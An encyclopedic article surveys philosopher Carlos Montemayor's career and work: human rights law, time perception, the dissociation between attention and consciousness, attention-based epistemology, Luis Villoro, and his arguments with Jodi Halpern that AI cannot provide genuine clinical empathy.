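# Carlos Montemayor: career and work in the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence

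## Education, academic posts and the route to artificial intelligence

Carlos Montemayor is a philosopher of mind and knowledge who has taught at San Francisco State University since 2009 and now chairs its philosophy department. His work bears on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through his claim that paying attention and having conscious experience are separate capacities. If he is right, an intelligent machine could in principle attend, reason and know things without feeling anything. He has also argued, with the psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern and the philosopher Abrol Fairweather, that machines cannot replace human empathy in healthcare. In a 2023 book, he argued that the existing framework of human rights should govern AI. He is not the Mexican novelist and poet of the same name; Eduardo de la Parra's 2004 review, *Reseña de "La unificación conceptual de los derechos humanos"*,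 gives the philosopher's full name as Carlos Montemayor Romo de Vivar.

In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) defines attention as the capacity to identify salient information while inhibiting the irrelevant, with relevance determined by the agent's own needs. He treats attention as a mental action, which is why it can be a basis for trust, responsibility and credit. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like from the inside, such as the feel of a pain or the look of a colour. Epistemic agency is the autonomous use of one's own abilities to gain knowledge and solve problems. On Montemayor's account, epistemic agency depends on attention and may not need phenomenal consciousness, though various kinds of moral and aesthetic experience may well need it.

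### From law to philosophy

Montemayor earned a law degree from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) in 2001, then moved to New York for a master's degree in philosophy at the New School for Social Research, which he finished in 2003. In 2009 he received a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University in New Jersey, together with a certificate in cognitive science. According to his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he joined San Francisco State University that summer. He was an assistant professor until 2014 and an associate professor until 2019, when he became a full professor. The university's faculty page, *Carlos Montemayor*, now lists him as "Professor and Chair".

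Montemayor's first publications were also in law. In 2001 he co-wrote a chapter on how the Mexican constitution incorporates international law, and in 2002 the Mexico City publisher Porrúa published his law thesis as *La Unificación Conceptual de los Derechos Humanos* (The Conceptual Unification of Human Rights). The book disputes two views held by many lawyers, that some civil rights are absolute and that civil and political rights should prevail whenever they conflict with social, economic and cultural ones. In his summary on the page *Legal Epistemology*, Montemayor traces both views to a false dichotomy between restraining the state's power and placing positive obligations on it. A right against torture is usually thought to require only restraint from the state, while a right to education requires it to build schools. But a right to a fair trial, a stock example from the wider debate,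 also requires courts, judges and public money. If most rights require the state both to refrain from some actions and to take others, the dichotomy cannot justify ranking one group of rights above the other.

That does not settle every conflict. A government short of money still has to choose, and there may be other reasons for ranking rights even though one has failed. Montemayor has written that he wants to return to the argument and make it clearer and more compelling.

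### Tracking objects and telling time

At Rutgers, Montemayor began doing experimental work with Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who studied how people keep track of several things at once. *Segregating targets and nontargets in depth eliminates inhibition of nontargets* (Haladjian, Montemayor and Pylyshyn, 2008) used a task called multiple object tracking. Eight or more identical objects appear on a screen, and several flash briefly to mark them as targets. All the objects then move unpredictably, and when they stop, the observer has to say which ones flashed. People can track four or five targets. Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that vision has a small number of "indexes", mechanisms that latch on to individual objects before the observer attends to them.

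To study what happens to the objects people are not tracking, experimenters can show a small dot during the movement and check whether observers notice it. How well observers detected dots on the nontargets suggested that they actively suppress those objects. The suppression vanished, however, when the nontargets sat on a different depth plane, where observers could easily filter them out, and related experiments found none for nontargets that stayed still. So the visual system does not suppress everything outside the target set. Montemayor's 2023 definition of attention also combines selecting some things with inhibiting others, although a theory of knowledge requires much more than a laboratory result about moving shapes.

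Montemayor's dissertation was titled *The Psychology of Time and its Philosophical Implications*, according to Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Carlos Montemayor*. He returned to the subject in his first book in English, *Minding Time* (2013), which starts from biological clocks. Periodic clocks, such as pendulums and the circadian rhythm, rely on a regular cycle. Interval clocks rely on steady accumulation or decay, like sand in an hourglass, and animals have a kind of internal stopwatch that works this way. Montemayor argues that these clocks let animals, including bees, scrub jays and humans, represent durations without conscious information or any representation of a self.

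Durations still have to connect to a "now", and the book's main proposal is that there are two "nows". One, the sensorial present, lets an organism treat signals from an event as belonging together, even though light arrives before sound and the senses take different times to process them. Each sense has its own window for simultaneity. People register sounds less than about 3 to 5 milliseconds apart as simultaneous, and the window for vision is around ten times wider. A further system combines the senses and treats signals as much as 250 milliseconds apart as simultaneous. The result is available to the whole organism and lets a baseball batter hit the ball, drop the bat and run at the right moments.

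The phenomenal present is longer than the sensorial present and belongs to conscious experience. Its lower bound is 300 to 500 milliseconds and its upper bound is about three seconds. Within it, people seem to experience movement and succession directly, as when they see a wave of the hand. The sensorial present represents events that happened at slightly different times as simultaneous, while the phenomenal present represents them as spread out over time.

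Montemayor used this distinction to try to resolve an old dispute about what William James called the specious present, the short stretch that people experience as "now". Some philosophers hold that to experience several things as unified, a person must be aware of them all in a single moment. Others hold that the awareness itself takes time. In Montemayor's view, the first group is describing the sensorial present and the second the phenomenal present. He assigned the sensorial present to access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that is available for reasoning and controlling action, and the phenomenal present to phenomenal consciousness.

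However, the sensorial present may not be conscious in either sense. Merino-Rajme (2017), in *Carlos Montemayor, Minding Time*, points out that for Block, information is not access conscious just because it is useful to the organism. The person must also be able to use it as a premise in reasoning. In Block's example of blindsight, a patient "guesses" which letter lies in a blind part of the visual field. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it. The timings that guide a batter's swing seem rather similar. Merino-Rajme adds that the first group of philosophers mean to describe phenomenal consciousness, so they would be unlikely to accept a defense on which they are right about something else.

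Merino-Rajme's objection weakens Montemayor's proposed reconciliation but does not affect his account of the clocks. It also bears on his later views, because the 2023 glossary describes access consciousness as an integrated, cross-sensory kind of attention that needs no particular felt quality, which makes it easier to place the sensorial present outside conscious experience. This description does not fully answer the objection, since the same entry still ties access to thought and decision-making.

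The reviewer of *Minding Time* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected to the book's mathematics. Montemayor claims that an animal's clock representations have the same structure as intervals on the real number line. Taken literally, that would give a finite nervous system uncountably many distinct representations. It also conflicts with the simultaneity windows, which limit how finely an animal can divide time. A weaker claim, that the representations preserve order and rough proportion, would avoid both difficulties and still seems enough for getting around in the world.

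### The turn to AI

Montemayor describes the influences on his AI work in the acknowledgments of the 2023 book. He thanks the Object Group in New York City, whose members included Pylyshyn, Harry Haladjian and the psychologists Susan Carey, Rochel Gelman and Anne Treisman. He writes that he learned from its discussions how various kinds of intelligence depend on the way attention organises objects in a scene. He also credits Alvin Goldman, a philosopher known for work on how groups and institutions produce knowledge, with a deep influence that shows in the last chapters, where Montemayor asks whether AI systems are best understood as collective agents.

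Montemayor describes Silicon Valley's influence on San Francisco as "palpable and omnipresent", and the university as an institution devoted to social justice. He says these surroundings gave the book its two themes, the philosophy and the politics of AI. His colleague and mentor Anita Silvers convinced him to combine them.

Silvers had joined the faculty in 1967 and later chaired the philosophy department. Polio had disabled her as a child, and she worked to bring disability services to college campuses across California, according to San Francisco State University's *Anita Silvers (1940 - 2019)*. Her work was an example of philosophy changing how institutions treat people, and Montemayor calls her activism a vital source of inspiration.

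The university started its Graduate Certificate in Ethical Artificial Intelligence in 2019, the year Silvers died. The computer scientist Dragutin Petkovic had come up with the idea the previous autumn. According to Rajan's *SF State program prepares participants to view AI through an ethical lens* (2023), he created the programme with Montemayor and Denise Kleinrichert of the business college. Before the launch, Montemayor said it would cover bias in the data behind law-enforcement and credit decisions (San Francisco State University, *SF State to Roll Out Certificate Focused on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2019). Kleinrichert, Montemayor and Petkovic's *San Francisco State University Graduate Certificate in Ethical AI* describes the certificate as open to professionals and graduate students, with or without expertise in AI.

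Montemayor's interest in AI predates the certificate. His first publication on the subject was a 2016 article on artificial consciousness, written with Haladjian a year after their book on attention and consciousness. He followed it with a 2020 "roadmap" for artificial general intelligence with Garrett Mindt, several articles in 2021, the 2023 book, and a joint comment on empathic AI in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The order suggests that he came to AI through the psychology of attention and later brought in politics, an interest that goes back to his legal training.

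### The work on Luis Villoro

Montemayor has also continued to work on Mexican philosophy, focusing on Luis Villoro (1922–2014). Villoro trained at UNAM, held fellowships in Paris and Munich, and late in life joined the cause of the Zapatistas, the movement for indigenous rights that rose against the Mexican state in 1994. In August 2026, Waller (2026) announced Montemayor's open access book *Knowledge and Freedom in the Work of Luis Villoro: Emancipatory Intelligence*. The book follows Villoro from his early writings on knowledge and Mexican history to Zapatismo, and centres on his view that education should unite knowledge with freedom.

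Villoro separated rationality from reasonableness. In a review of *La Razón Disruptiva, Antología compilada por Guillermo Hurtado*, Montemayor (2024) illustrates the difference with American slavery: the legal system that upheld it was rational but unreasonable, and disrupting it was an epistemic as well as a moral duty. Villoro also thought that nobody has a finished model of justice to aim at, so people should start from the exclusion, poverty and oppression in front of them and work to eliminate these. Even the norms for belief are social duties paired with rights. The duty to maintain one's independence of mind, for example, is paired with a right not to be manipulated.

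In *Luis Villoro y el principio de no exclusión*, Montemayor (2023) uses an analogy from language to relate exclusion from knowledge to exclusion from political life. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that when a speaker misuses a word, listeners have to assume that the speaker is rational, means to communicate and has mostly true beliefs. Communication is impossible without this "charity", so listeners may not treat the mistake as a reason to exclude the speaker. Montemayor derives two duties from the same principle. Members of a community must actively help disadvantaged members to share in its knowledge, and must work with them to remove the conditions that marginalise them. The theorist Malcolm Bull calls this clemency, but Montemayor declines to use the term because clemency still depends on the kindness of the powerful.

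Davidson's principle of charity is easier to extend to politics as a duty than as a necessity. A listener who refuses to apply it fails to understand the speaker, but a ruling group that refuses to accommodate anyone may keep ruling without difficulty. Montemayor therefore needs a moral reason for accommodation, and Villoro's insistence on human dignity can provide one.

Montemayor argues that people also cannot rely on rules of language to recognize when someone needs accommodating, and have to notice who has been silenced. He therefore interprets Villoro's reasonableness as a capacity for attention that does not reduce to beliefs or systems of belief. The emphasis on attention is largely Montemayor's own. The passages from Villoro in the article's introduction are about beliefs, interests and duties.

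## Attention, consciousness and knowledge: the books with Haladjian and Fairweather

Montemayor developed his account of attention in two co-written books. He wrote *Consciousness, Attention, and Conscious Attention* (2015) with Harry Haladjian, a cognitive scientist who had worked with him on Pylyshyn's object-tracking experiments. In *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention* (2017), Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather used attention to explain knowledge.

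### Why attention and consciousness cannot be identical

Montemayor and Haladjian argue that attention and consciousness are distinct, although people are usually aware of what they attend to. They call this separation the consciousness-attention dissociation (CAD). The philosopher Jesse Prinz, by contrast, comes close to treating the two as the same. On his view, people are conscious of information when attention makes it available to working memory, the short-term store they use for thinking and acting.

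The question is hard to settle by experiment alone. Christopher Mole (2015), a philosopher who reviewed *Consciousness, Attention, and Conscious Attention*, illustrates the difficulty with work by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. Their participants concentrated on two crossed lines while a word flashed in the centre of their visual field. Many never noticed the word, but participants typically noticed their own first name, unless the experimenters had changed a vowel in it. Perhaps the name drew their attention and they became conscious of it as a result, or perhaps they became conscious of it without attending to it. Choosing between these explanations already requires a way to tell when someone is attending.

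Montemayor and Haladjian tried to avoid this difficulty by asking how attention and consciousness evolved. They start from the different ways researchers define the two. In the Brains Blog's *Summary of "Consciousness, Attention, and Conscious Attention"*, they define attention by its function, as a group of mechanisms that select and enhance perceptual information for action and thought, and phenomenal consciousness by its felt character. Researchers disagree about what function, if any, this felt character has.

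Attention also comes in several forms. Feature-based attention selects properties such as colour or motion, while spatial attention works like a spotlight that can widen, narrow or move even when the eyes stay still. Object-based attention binds features into an object that the observer can follow, and cross-modal attention combines information from different senses. People can also attend to concepts, as when someone sees the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. They can direct their attention deliberately, and experts can become so absorbed in a task that concentrating takes no effort.

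The basic forms of attention seem to be very old. In *On the evolution of conscious attention*, a 2015 article based on the book, Haladjian and Montemayor point out that fruit flies can select features of their surroundings, although their lineage split from ours about 500 million years ago. On most accounts, consciousness came much later. Some theorists identify it with a "global workspace" that broadcasts information across the brain, which would require complex mechanisms built on top of the older forms of attention. Others think consciousness is a by-product with no function, in which case it cannot be the same as attention, which has a function. Haladjian and Montemayor conclude that, either way, some attention existed before consciousness, so the two cannot be identical.

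They also rely on studies in which people attend to things they cannot see. In a 2008 study by Bob Kentridge and two colleagues, observers looked at pairs of coloured discs. A coloured ring appeared just after each disc and masked it, so the observers never saw the discs. They named a ring's colour faster when the hidden disc matched it than when it did not, and the size of this effect depended on where they were attending. Attention therefore changed how the brain processed the discs without making them visible.

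Some of Haladjian and Montemayor's evidence is less direct. They cite an experiment that paired an irrelevant sound with a particular visual stimulus without making the pairing obvious. After training, the participants' performance showed that they had learned the association. They did not notice what they had learned, but they may well have been conscious of both the sound and the visual stimulus.

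### What conscious attention is for

The two capacities still overlap. Montemayor and Haladjian call the overlap conscious attention, meaning attention to contents that a person is aware of and could report. In *Conscious Attention and Evolution*, on the Brains Blog, they suggest several uses for it. It might combine information from different senses, so that a person can act on a single object or event. It might support empathy and so help people live together. It might also force an animal to engage fully with its surroundings, as when the sight of a predator causes fear and drives everything else out of mind.

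They present these as hypotheses that need testing. They also cite research in which the brain integrates information without awareness, which makes the first hypothesis less secure. If that can happen, integration alone does not explain why any of the information is felt.

### The replies of Mole and Kentridge

The book arranges theories of attention and consciousness on a spectrum from identity to complete separation, with three degrees of dissociation in between, Types A, B and C. Mole found the scheme confused. Type A is supposed to make attention necessary for consciousness, yet the book's diagram shows some consciousness outside attention. The book describes Type C as allowing many types of conscious attention in one passage and very few cases of it in another. The spectrum also has no natural place for the view of the early psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who thought that attention was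 the clear foreground of consciousness. On Wundt's view, people are conscious of much that they do not attend to, but attention is itself a kind of consciousness.

Mole's more serious objection is that Montemayor and Haladjian prove less than they claim. They say that their conclusion holds however one defines the terms, but they assume that basic attention includes selection by low-level sensory mechanisms. Prinz accepts that such selection can occur without experience, but he reserves the word "attention" for the process that passes information to working memory. Montemayor and Haladjian also say that some form of cross-modal attention is probably necessary for consciousness. So they have argued that attention can occur without consciousness, but not that consciousness can occur without attention.

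They come closest to an answer in the 2015 article, which presents Prinz with a dilemma. He has to say either that every animal that navigates by selecting features is conscious, or that this selection is not really attention. They find both options "highly problematic", since psychologists widely accept the basic forms as attention. But this is mainly a reason for Prinz to change his vocabulary. He could call low-level selection "attention" and still hold that consciousness is whatever becomes available to working memory, so Mole's objection stands. *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, a 2025 article on a rival theory of consciousness, also takes the evidence to support only a partial dissociation, in which attention is not sufficient for consciousness but some form of attention is necessary.

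Kentridge, whose masking experiment supports the book, wrote on the Brains Blog that the evolutionary argument was novel and interesting, but that he knew of very little research comparing attention across species. He doubted that anyone had looked for anything beyond spatial selection in non-mammals. The authors agreed that there was little such work, but pointed to neurons in dragonflies that pick out prey among distractors, a possible case of selection by feature.

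This matters because the argument depends on attention having evolved before consciousness. To show that it did, one needs to identify animals that had attention but lacked consciousness. The authors note that people do not usually regard invertebrates as conscious. But if insects do feel something, their ability to attend does not show that attention came first.

### What a machine could have

Haladjian and Montemayor (2016) applied the CAD to machines in *Artificial consciousness and the consciousness-attention dissociation*. They grant that AI might achieve attention, access consciousness, rationality and competent speech, but they expect it to lack feelings, and therefore empathy and the experience of beauty. It would also lack moral standing, which they take to require feeling. They borrow the sociologist Sherry Turkle's contrast between simulated thinking, which may be thinking, and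 simulated feeling, which can never be feeling.

Haladjian and Montemayor's criticism of AI differs from John Searle's. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding them. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Haladjian and Montemayor agree with Searle's critics about understanding, but they share Searle's view that feeling is essentially biological. Their criticism covers feelings in animals that have no language.

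The CAD supports part of this. If attention can operate without consciousness in humans, then building attention into a machine doesn't ensure that the machine will feel anything, though it might come to feel something in another way. The authors write in one place that phenomenal consciousness "cannot be implemented in machines" and in another that feelings in machines are unlikely. The dissociation justifies only some caution about attributing feelings to machines that attend.

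They support the stronger claim with an argument about halting. An attention routine ends when its task is complete, as a search ends when the target is found. Regret is not the end point of any such routine, and consciousness does not stop when a task is complete. Because they take halting to be essential to computation, they infer that consciousness is not computational.

But many useful programs run indefinitely, including operating systems and the software that keeps a building at a steady temperature. The "halting problem" in computer science also refers to something else, the fact that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Haladjian and Montemayor (2023) later compared conscious processing to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady, and contrasted it with attention, which has a goal and a systematic structure of inputs and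 outputs. This comparison avoids the mistake about halting, but machines can also maintain steady states.

The 2016 paper also draws on research into colour vision. Cones in the eye let people distinguish shades, while an older system that uses the pigment melanopsin affects daily rhythms and mood. A machine could match human colour discrimination but lack the emotion that is part of the same experience in people. This is a good reason to doubt that recognising red amounts to experiencing it as humans do. It is less clear why engineers could not also build a counterpart to the second system, though doing so would leave open whether the machine felt anything.

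Researchers have continued trying to build conscious machines. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, emphasises that the global workspace combines well with Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. Haladjian and Montemayor had already objected that Graziano's theory does not explain how a mechanical system becomes aware. In their view, a machine built this way would have at most access consciousness. Showing that it had more would be difficult, and Elamrani discusses how to evaluate artificial systems' internal states as a separate problem.

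### Knowledge as a skill of attention

If a machine without feelings can be an epistemic agent, knowledge has to come from something other than feeling. In *Consequences of the dissociation between consciousness and attention*, on the Brains Blog, Montemayor and Haladjian discuss Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who understands colour vision but has never seen red. They say that Mary can make responsible judgements about colour but cannot empathise with people who see it. Mary has other experiences, so the example separates knowledge of colour only from the experience of colour.

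Montemayor and Fairweather give an account of what such knowledge consists in. Fairweather is a virtue epistemologist who edited two collections in the field in 2014, according to Philosophie.ch. Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the abilities of the person who has it. For example, someone who reads a sign saying that a bridge is closed knows that it is closed, unlike someone who guesses correctly, because the reader's success comes from their eyesight and ability to read.

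Eyesight and memory mostly work automatically, however, so it is unclear why the person should get the credit. Ernest Sosa's answer relies on a second-order judgement, in which people affirm that their own judgement is sound. Fairweather and Montemayor, in *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention*, think this demands too much reflection. A juggler does not think about each movement, but the performance is the juggler's own because many automatic processes work together towards a goal. They call this coordination "dexterity", a term they take from the Russian scientist Nikolai Bernstein, and argue that attention provides it in thinking as well as in movement.

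Fairweather and Montemayor adapt an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey to explain when such coordination succeeds. Roughly, a belief is in good standing if acting on it would satisfy a desire. Suppose a woman wants her keys, believes they are in the drawer, and would get them by opening it. Fairweather and Montemayor also require that her success be due to her abilities, such as noticing where she left the keys, and not to luck.

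Fairweather and Montemayor count the ability to ignore irrelevant facts as part of the skill, and call it "virtuous insensitivity". Someone looking for keys could also consider the colour of the walls, the date and a vast number of other facts. The goal makes most of these irrelevant, and a person who could not disregard them would never finish. Fairweather and Montemayor explain curiosity in the same way. It directs people to a question largely by making them insensitive to everything else, and satisfying it well includes knowing when to stop. The two later edited *Linguistic Luck* (2023), a collection about what threatens communication and what protects it from luck.

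Mohan Matthen, who reviewed the 2017 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubted that general abilities can settle whether someone knows a particular thing. He imagines Carrie, an excellent judge of character who cannot explain her judgements. The same ability leads her to judge Harry correctly and to overestimate Thomas. Her talent explains why people trust her, but it does not show whether she knows the truth about Harry. Fairweather and Montemayor could reply that she does know it, provided that her ability produced this success, even if nobody can tell that it did. They would then need a way to tell the successes her ability produced from the lucky ones without relying on her reasoning.

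Matthen also objected to virtuous insensitivity. Early AI programs that reasoned from explicit rules ran into the "frame problem". A program with rules stating that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position could not infer what colour a white cup would be after someone moved it to the garden. It had no rule that moving a cup leaves its colour unchanged, and such a rule would sometimes be false, because someone might move the cup into a tank of paint. Matthen found it hard to see how ignoring the effects of movement could produce knowledge. An agent has to recognise when it is safe to ignore something, and calling that ability a virtue does not explain how it works.

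He regretted that the book did not consider neural networks, which learn from examples rather than reasoning through steps that anyone can attend to. Today's language models are neural networks, and they can answer the question about the cup without being given a rule about what to ignore. So a system can learn what to ignore, but Fairweather and Montemayor would still have to show that this learned selection is the agent's own achievement.

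### Does intelligence need consciousness?

Montemayor said in an AITEC Podcast interview (*#2 Carlos Montemayor*) that the most unpopular claim in his 2023 book was that intelligence does not need consciousness.

Montemayor defended it with the example of bees. A bee that has found food performs a "waggle dance", whose movements convey the food's location. Another bee has to pick out the relevant features of the dance, interpret them and fly to the right place. Montemayor explains how the second bee succeeds by its attention to the right cues, without mentioning what the dance is like for it. He allows that the bee may have experiences. His explanation would work either way, so it shows that we can explain the bee's navigation without mentioning experience, but not that the bee could navigate without having any. One could explain how a person reads a map in much the same terms, even though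 the person does have experiences.

Reasoning is a harder case. As Montemayor presents him, the philosopher Paul Boghossian asks how a person sees that a conclusion follows from its premises. If this meant applying a rule, the person would need a further rule to justify applying it, and so on without end. Boghossian stops the regress with a conscious "intellectual seeming" that the inference is true. Montemayor agrees that inference is a mental action, but thinks attention is what takes a person from the premises to the conclusion. Someone can follow an algebra lecture closely and still fail to solve the problem, because their attention has not led them to the answer.

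Montemayor adds an example from chess. He says that he is not very good at it, but that his moves feel great to him, and probably feel much the same as a strong player's moves do to the strong player. The difference is that the strong player attends to far fewer things, the ones that matter. This is a good argument that a sense of being right is not enough for reasoning well, but it does not show that people could reason without one.

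Attention alone doesn't answer Boghossian's question either. Hearing "salt" may make someone think of "pepper" without inferring anything. Montemayor needs to say what makes a mental transition an inference, and the 2017 book suggests that it must come from a reliable ability to reach the right conclusions. Boghossian's supporters could object that a reasoner must also be able to see, from their own point of view, why the conclusion follows. They and Montemayor disagree about whether that requires a conscious experience.

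Montemayor treats the dissociation as an empirical claim and the independence of intelligence from consciousness as a conceptual one. He argues that people attribute intelligence on the basis of performance that others can check, and that such performance requires attention, not a particular kind of experience. The empirical claim cannot establish the conceptual one, because the attention that occurs without consciousness might not be the kind that intelligence needs. An unseen disc can make someone respond a little faster, but proving a theorem takes sustained and deliberate work with concepts. In their Brains Blog post on evolution, Montemayor and Haladjian themselves list attention to concepts and voluntary attention among the forms of conscious attention.

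It is also not enough that others can check the performance. People judge from behaviour whether someone is in pain too, yet pain requires feeling. Montemayor could reply that intelligence is different because it consists in solving problems, by whatever means. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but his own theory also requires that the success be due to the agent's abilities. Whether those abilities can exist without consciousness is still open.

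A machine that reasoned well, and that we had good reason to think was not conscious, would be better evidence than bees or masked discs. But Montemayor cannot use ChatGPT as evidence, because he denies that it pays attention at all. He says it responds to prompts very successfully but has no needs of its own.

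## Why machines cannot replace human empathy in healthcare: the work with Jodi Halpern

Montemayor's view that AI systems have no needs or motives of their own also shapes his writing on medicine. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that a machine cannot have the empathy that good medical care depends on, and that offering patients an imitation would be wrong. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had by then been writing about empathy in medicine for two decades. Her 2001 book *From Detached Concern to Empathy* criticised the ideal of a doctor who understands patients' emotions but stays unmoved by them. She also co-wrote a 2020 article on the ethics of giving artificial companions to older people with cognitive impairment.

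Psychologists often divide empathy into three capacities. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while remaining aware that it belongs to the other person. Motivational empathy is concern for the person's welfare and a readiness to help. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), Rubin, Arnon and colleagues expect AI to match or surpass people at recognising emotions, but they find no emotional or motivational empathy in current systems. Montemayor and colleagues fear that a machine with only cognitive empathy would resemble psychopaths, who can be very good at recognising emotions but feel no remorse.

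### An obstacle of principle

Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy is imagining, with one's own emotions as a guide, what a particular moment means or feels like to a particular patient.
2. The medical benefits of empathy depend on the patient's sense that the clinician is responding in this way as they talk.
3. Nobody can respond in this way just by working out a patient's feelings from evidence. It takes emotional resonance, and attention that comes from wanting to help.
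4. AI systems can only apply rules and general patterns to data about a patient, and they do not want anything.
5. AI systems therefore cannot have clinical empathy.

Research on doctors and patients supports the benefits of empathy. Patients often begin with hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal more once the doctor seems attuned to them. This helps with diagnosis, since a doctor needs to know whether a patient became depressed after being too exhausted to work or became exhausted by depressing thoughts. Patients also fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations. The best predictor of whether patients follow recommendations is trust in the doctor, and they tend to trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them.

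Montemayor and colleagues rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein for the claim that empathy is not inference. Someone who says "My head aches" is expressing pain, as people also do by wincing, without consulting any evidence. So a doctor who recognises a patient's grief finds herself moved as she listens, rather than recalling how she looks when she grieves and matching this to the patient's face. She cannot be moved at will, but she can choose to pay attention, which often has that effect and makes the patient's situation easier to imagine.

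Montemayor and Halpern call the obstacle to machine empathy one of principle because better designs and more computing power would only improve the machine's inferences. They also draw on Montemayor and Fairweather's theory of knowledge, in which a success belongs to an agent only if it comes from the agent's own abilities. In their view, a system with no wish to help can say the right thing to a patient only by accident.

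"Accident" is a misleading word here. If engineers train and test a chatbot so that it reliably comforts patients, its success is not luck, even if it has no concern for anyone. The description of AI is also too narrow. The paper claims that AI systems can only match other people's expressions to the systems' own internal states, but language models learn how people respond to distress from vast amounts of text. These models may still lack empathy, but an argument that empathic AI is impossible in principle has to cover every way of building a machine.

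The studies also do not show that the benefits require real empathy, because they concern what patients perceive. A doctor who felt nothing but had an excellent bedside manner might get the same results, and so might a machine that patients mistook for a doctor. The three authors need their ethical argument to rule out a convincing imitation.

### Giving a patient bad news

Suppose a doctor tells a woman that she has cancer and needs surgery. The woman nods but stops asking questions. The doctor notices, feels some of her alarm and asks what worries her most. The woman says she looks after a disabled son and nobody else can. They talk about who could help, and she begins to plan. In the research that Montemayor and colleagues cite, cancer patients who sensed such empathy sought treatment and support groups more actively, while others stayed confused and anxious for longer.

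A chatbot could ask the patient the same question and suggest the same plan, but it could not worry about her. If she thought she was writing to a doctor, she might benefit, but only because someone had deceived her. If she knew it was a chatbot, Montemayor and Halpern would not expect the same benefits, though they say researchers should test this.

They call AI's imitation of empathy "empathy\*". At one point they say that AI cannot achieve even this, because it does not pay attention, but they go on to discuss how people might use empathy\*. Their ethical objection is that it misleads patients and could lower everyone's expectations. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and calling a program empathic makes this reduction easier to accept, even if patients know they are talking to AI.

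They still see enormous potential for AI in diagnosis, data gathering and resource allocation. They also think a "smart journal" could help people reflect on their emotions, perhaps with tools from cognitive behavioural therapy, provided that nobody calls it empathy. Robotic pets are harder to judge. Some evidence suggests that they reduce loneliness in people with mild to moderate dementia, but some of these people may believe the pets are real. Halpern and her co-authors on the companions article preferred supervised visits with real animals, or AI that connects people with one another.

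### People who rely on simulated empathy

*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern et al., 2024) considers the question from the perspective of people who receive empathic responses from AI. The two-page comment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and its ten authors included Montemayor, Fairweather and the psychologist Anat Perry. The question is difficult because someone may well feel better after talking to a chatbot.

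In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted without their knowing it was unreal. Many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to it, which suggests that they want some things to be real, not just to feel real. Being cared for is plausibly one of those things. If so, a person who relies on a chatbot for comfort can feel satisfied and still be missing something important.

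Rubin and colleagues, who include Perry, suggest that a chatbot's empathy might lack the effort and selectiveness of human concern. People tend to save their concern for those who matter to them because it takes time and emotional effort, while a chatbot would respond just as warmly to anyone. They note that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to, and warn that a service with only bots could leave some callers worse off or dependent on it.

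Others welcome simulated empathy because human empathy is limited. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, points out that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people, and proposes that this could improve human welfare. In an experiment described in Nautilus, about 60 per cent of participants preferred to hear from a chatbot right away rather than wait for a human reply.

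Some early evidence supports the worry about expectations. In four preregistered studies, Shastry and Gray (2026), in *Go Cry to Gpt*, found that people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting others to ChatGPT, spent less time on comforting, and were less inclined to help. The effects were short-term and the studies did not involve doctors, but this is the kind of change that Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather predicted.

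### Unemotional machines

In chapter 4 of his 2023 book, Montemayor extends the argument from medicine to morality in general. He considers Alan Turing's idea of a machine that learns as a child does, and grants that it might become an excellent reasoner. Having no need for sleep and no fear of death could help it. But it would have no emotional needs, so it could not understand why people value some things far above others.

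He illustrates this with an example from the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, an autopilot that can keep passengers safe and comfortable. If one passenger is ill and others want a thrilling ride, a human pilot knows whose needs come first because she has needs of her own. Programmers could give the autopilot a rule about sick passengers, but Montemayor thinks it would follow the rule without understanding why illness matters more than excitement.

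The chapter distinguishes two kinds of AI. Extensionally equivalent intelligence (EEI) matches human performance but serves no needs of the machine's own, while intensionally equivalent intelligence (IEI) serves the agent's own needs. Montemayor thinks IEI may be possible in matters of knowledge but not in morality, where a machine could only imitate concern. If people trusted the imitation, it could manipulate them very effectively. He concludes that nobody should put AI systems in situations that require moral competence.

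He also thinks conscious experience has a role in ethics that it doesn't have in reasoning. In his view, conscious intuitions can help to justify moral judgements because actually feeling empathy is central to moral motivation.

The book and the 2021 paper give different reasons why machines cannot replace human empathy. In the book, the main obstacle is that machines have no felt experience, so a machine that did feel might overcome it. In the paper, Montemayor and colleagues deny that their argument depends on what empathy feels like to the person giving it. The patient has to feel something, but what matters in the doctor is attention to the patient and the motive behind it. They say that even a conscious machine made of chips would lack this motive, a claim that requires an explanation of why no machine could ever acquire it. In a later post, excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions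 to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, Montemayor says that the issue is "not merely the biochemical substrate of emotions", which suggests that he wants to keep both reasons.

One of the book's own examples shows that a person can care about someone in pain without sharing that feeling. Some people are born unable to feel pain. They learn to respond sensibly to injuries, but Montemayor says they cannot empathise with people in pain. Such a person can still be very upset that a friend is suffering and do everything possible to help. A machine's inability to feel a patient's pain would therefore not be enough to show that it could not care.

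### Are today's systems the wrong test?

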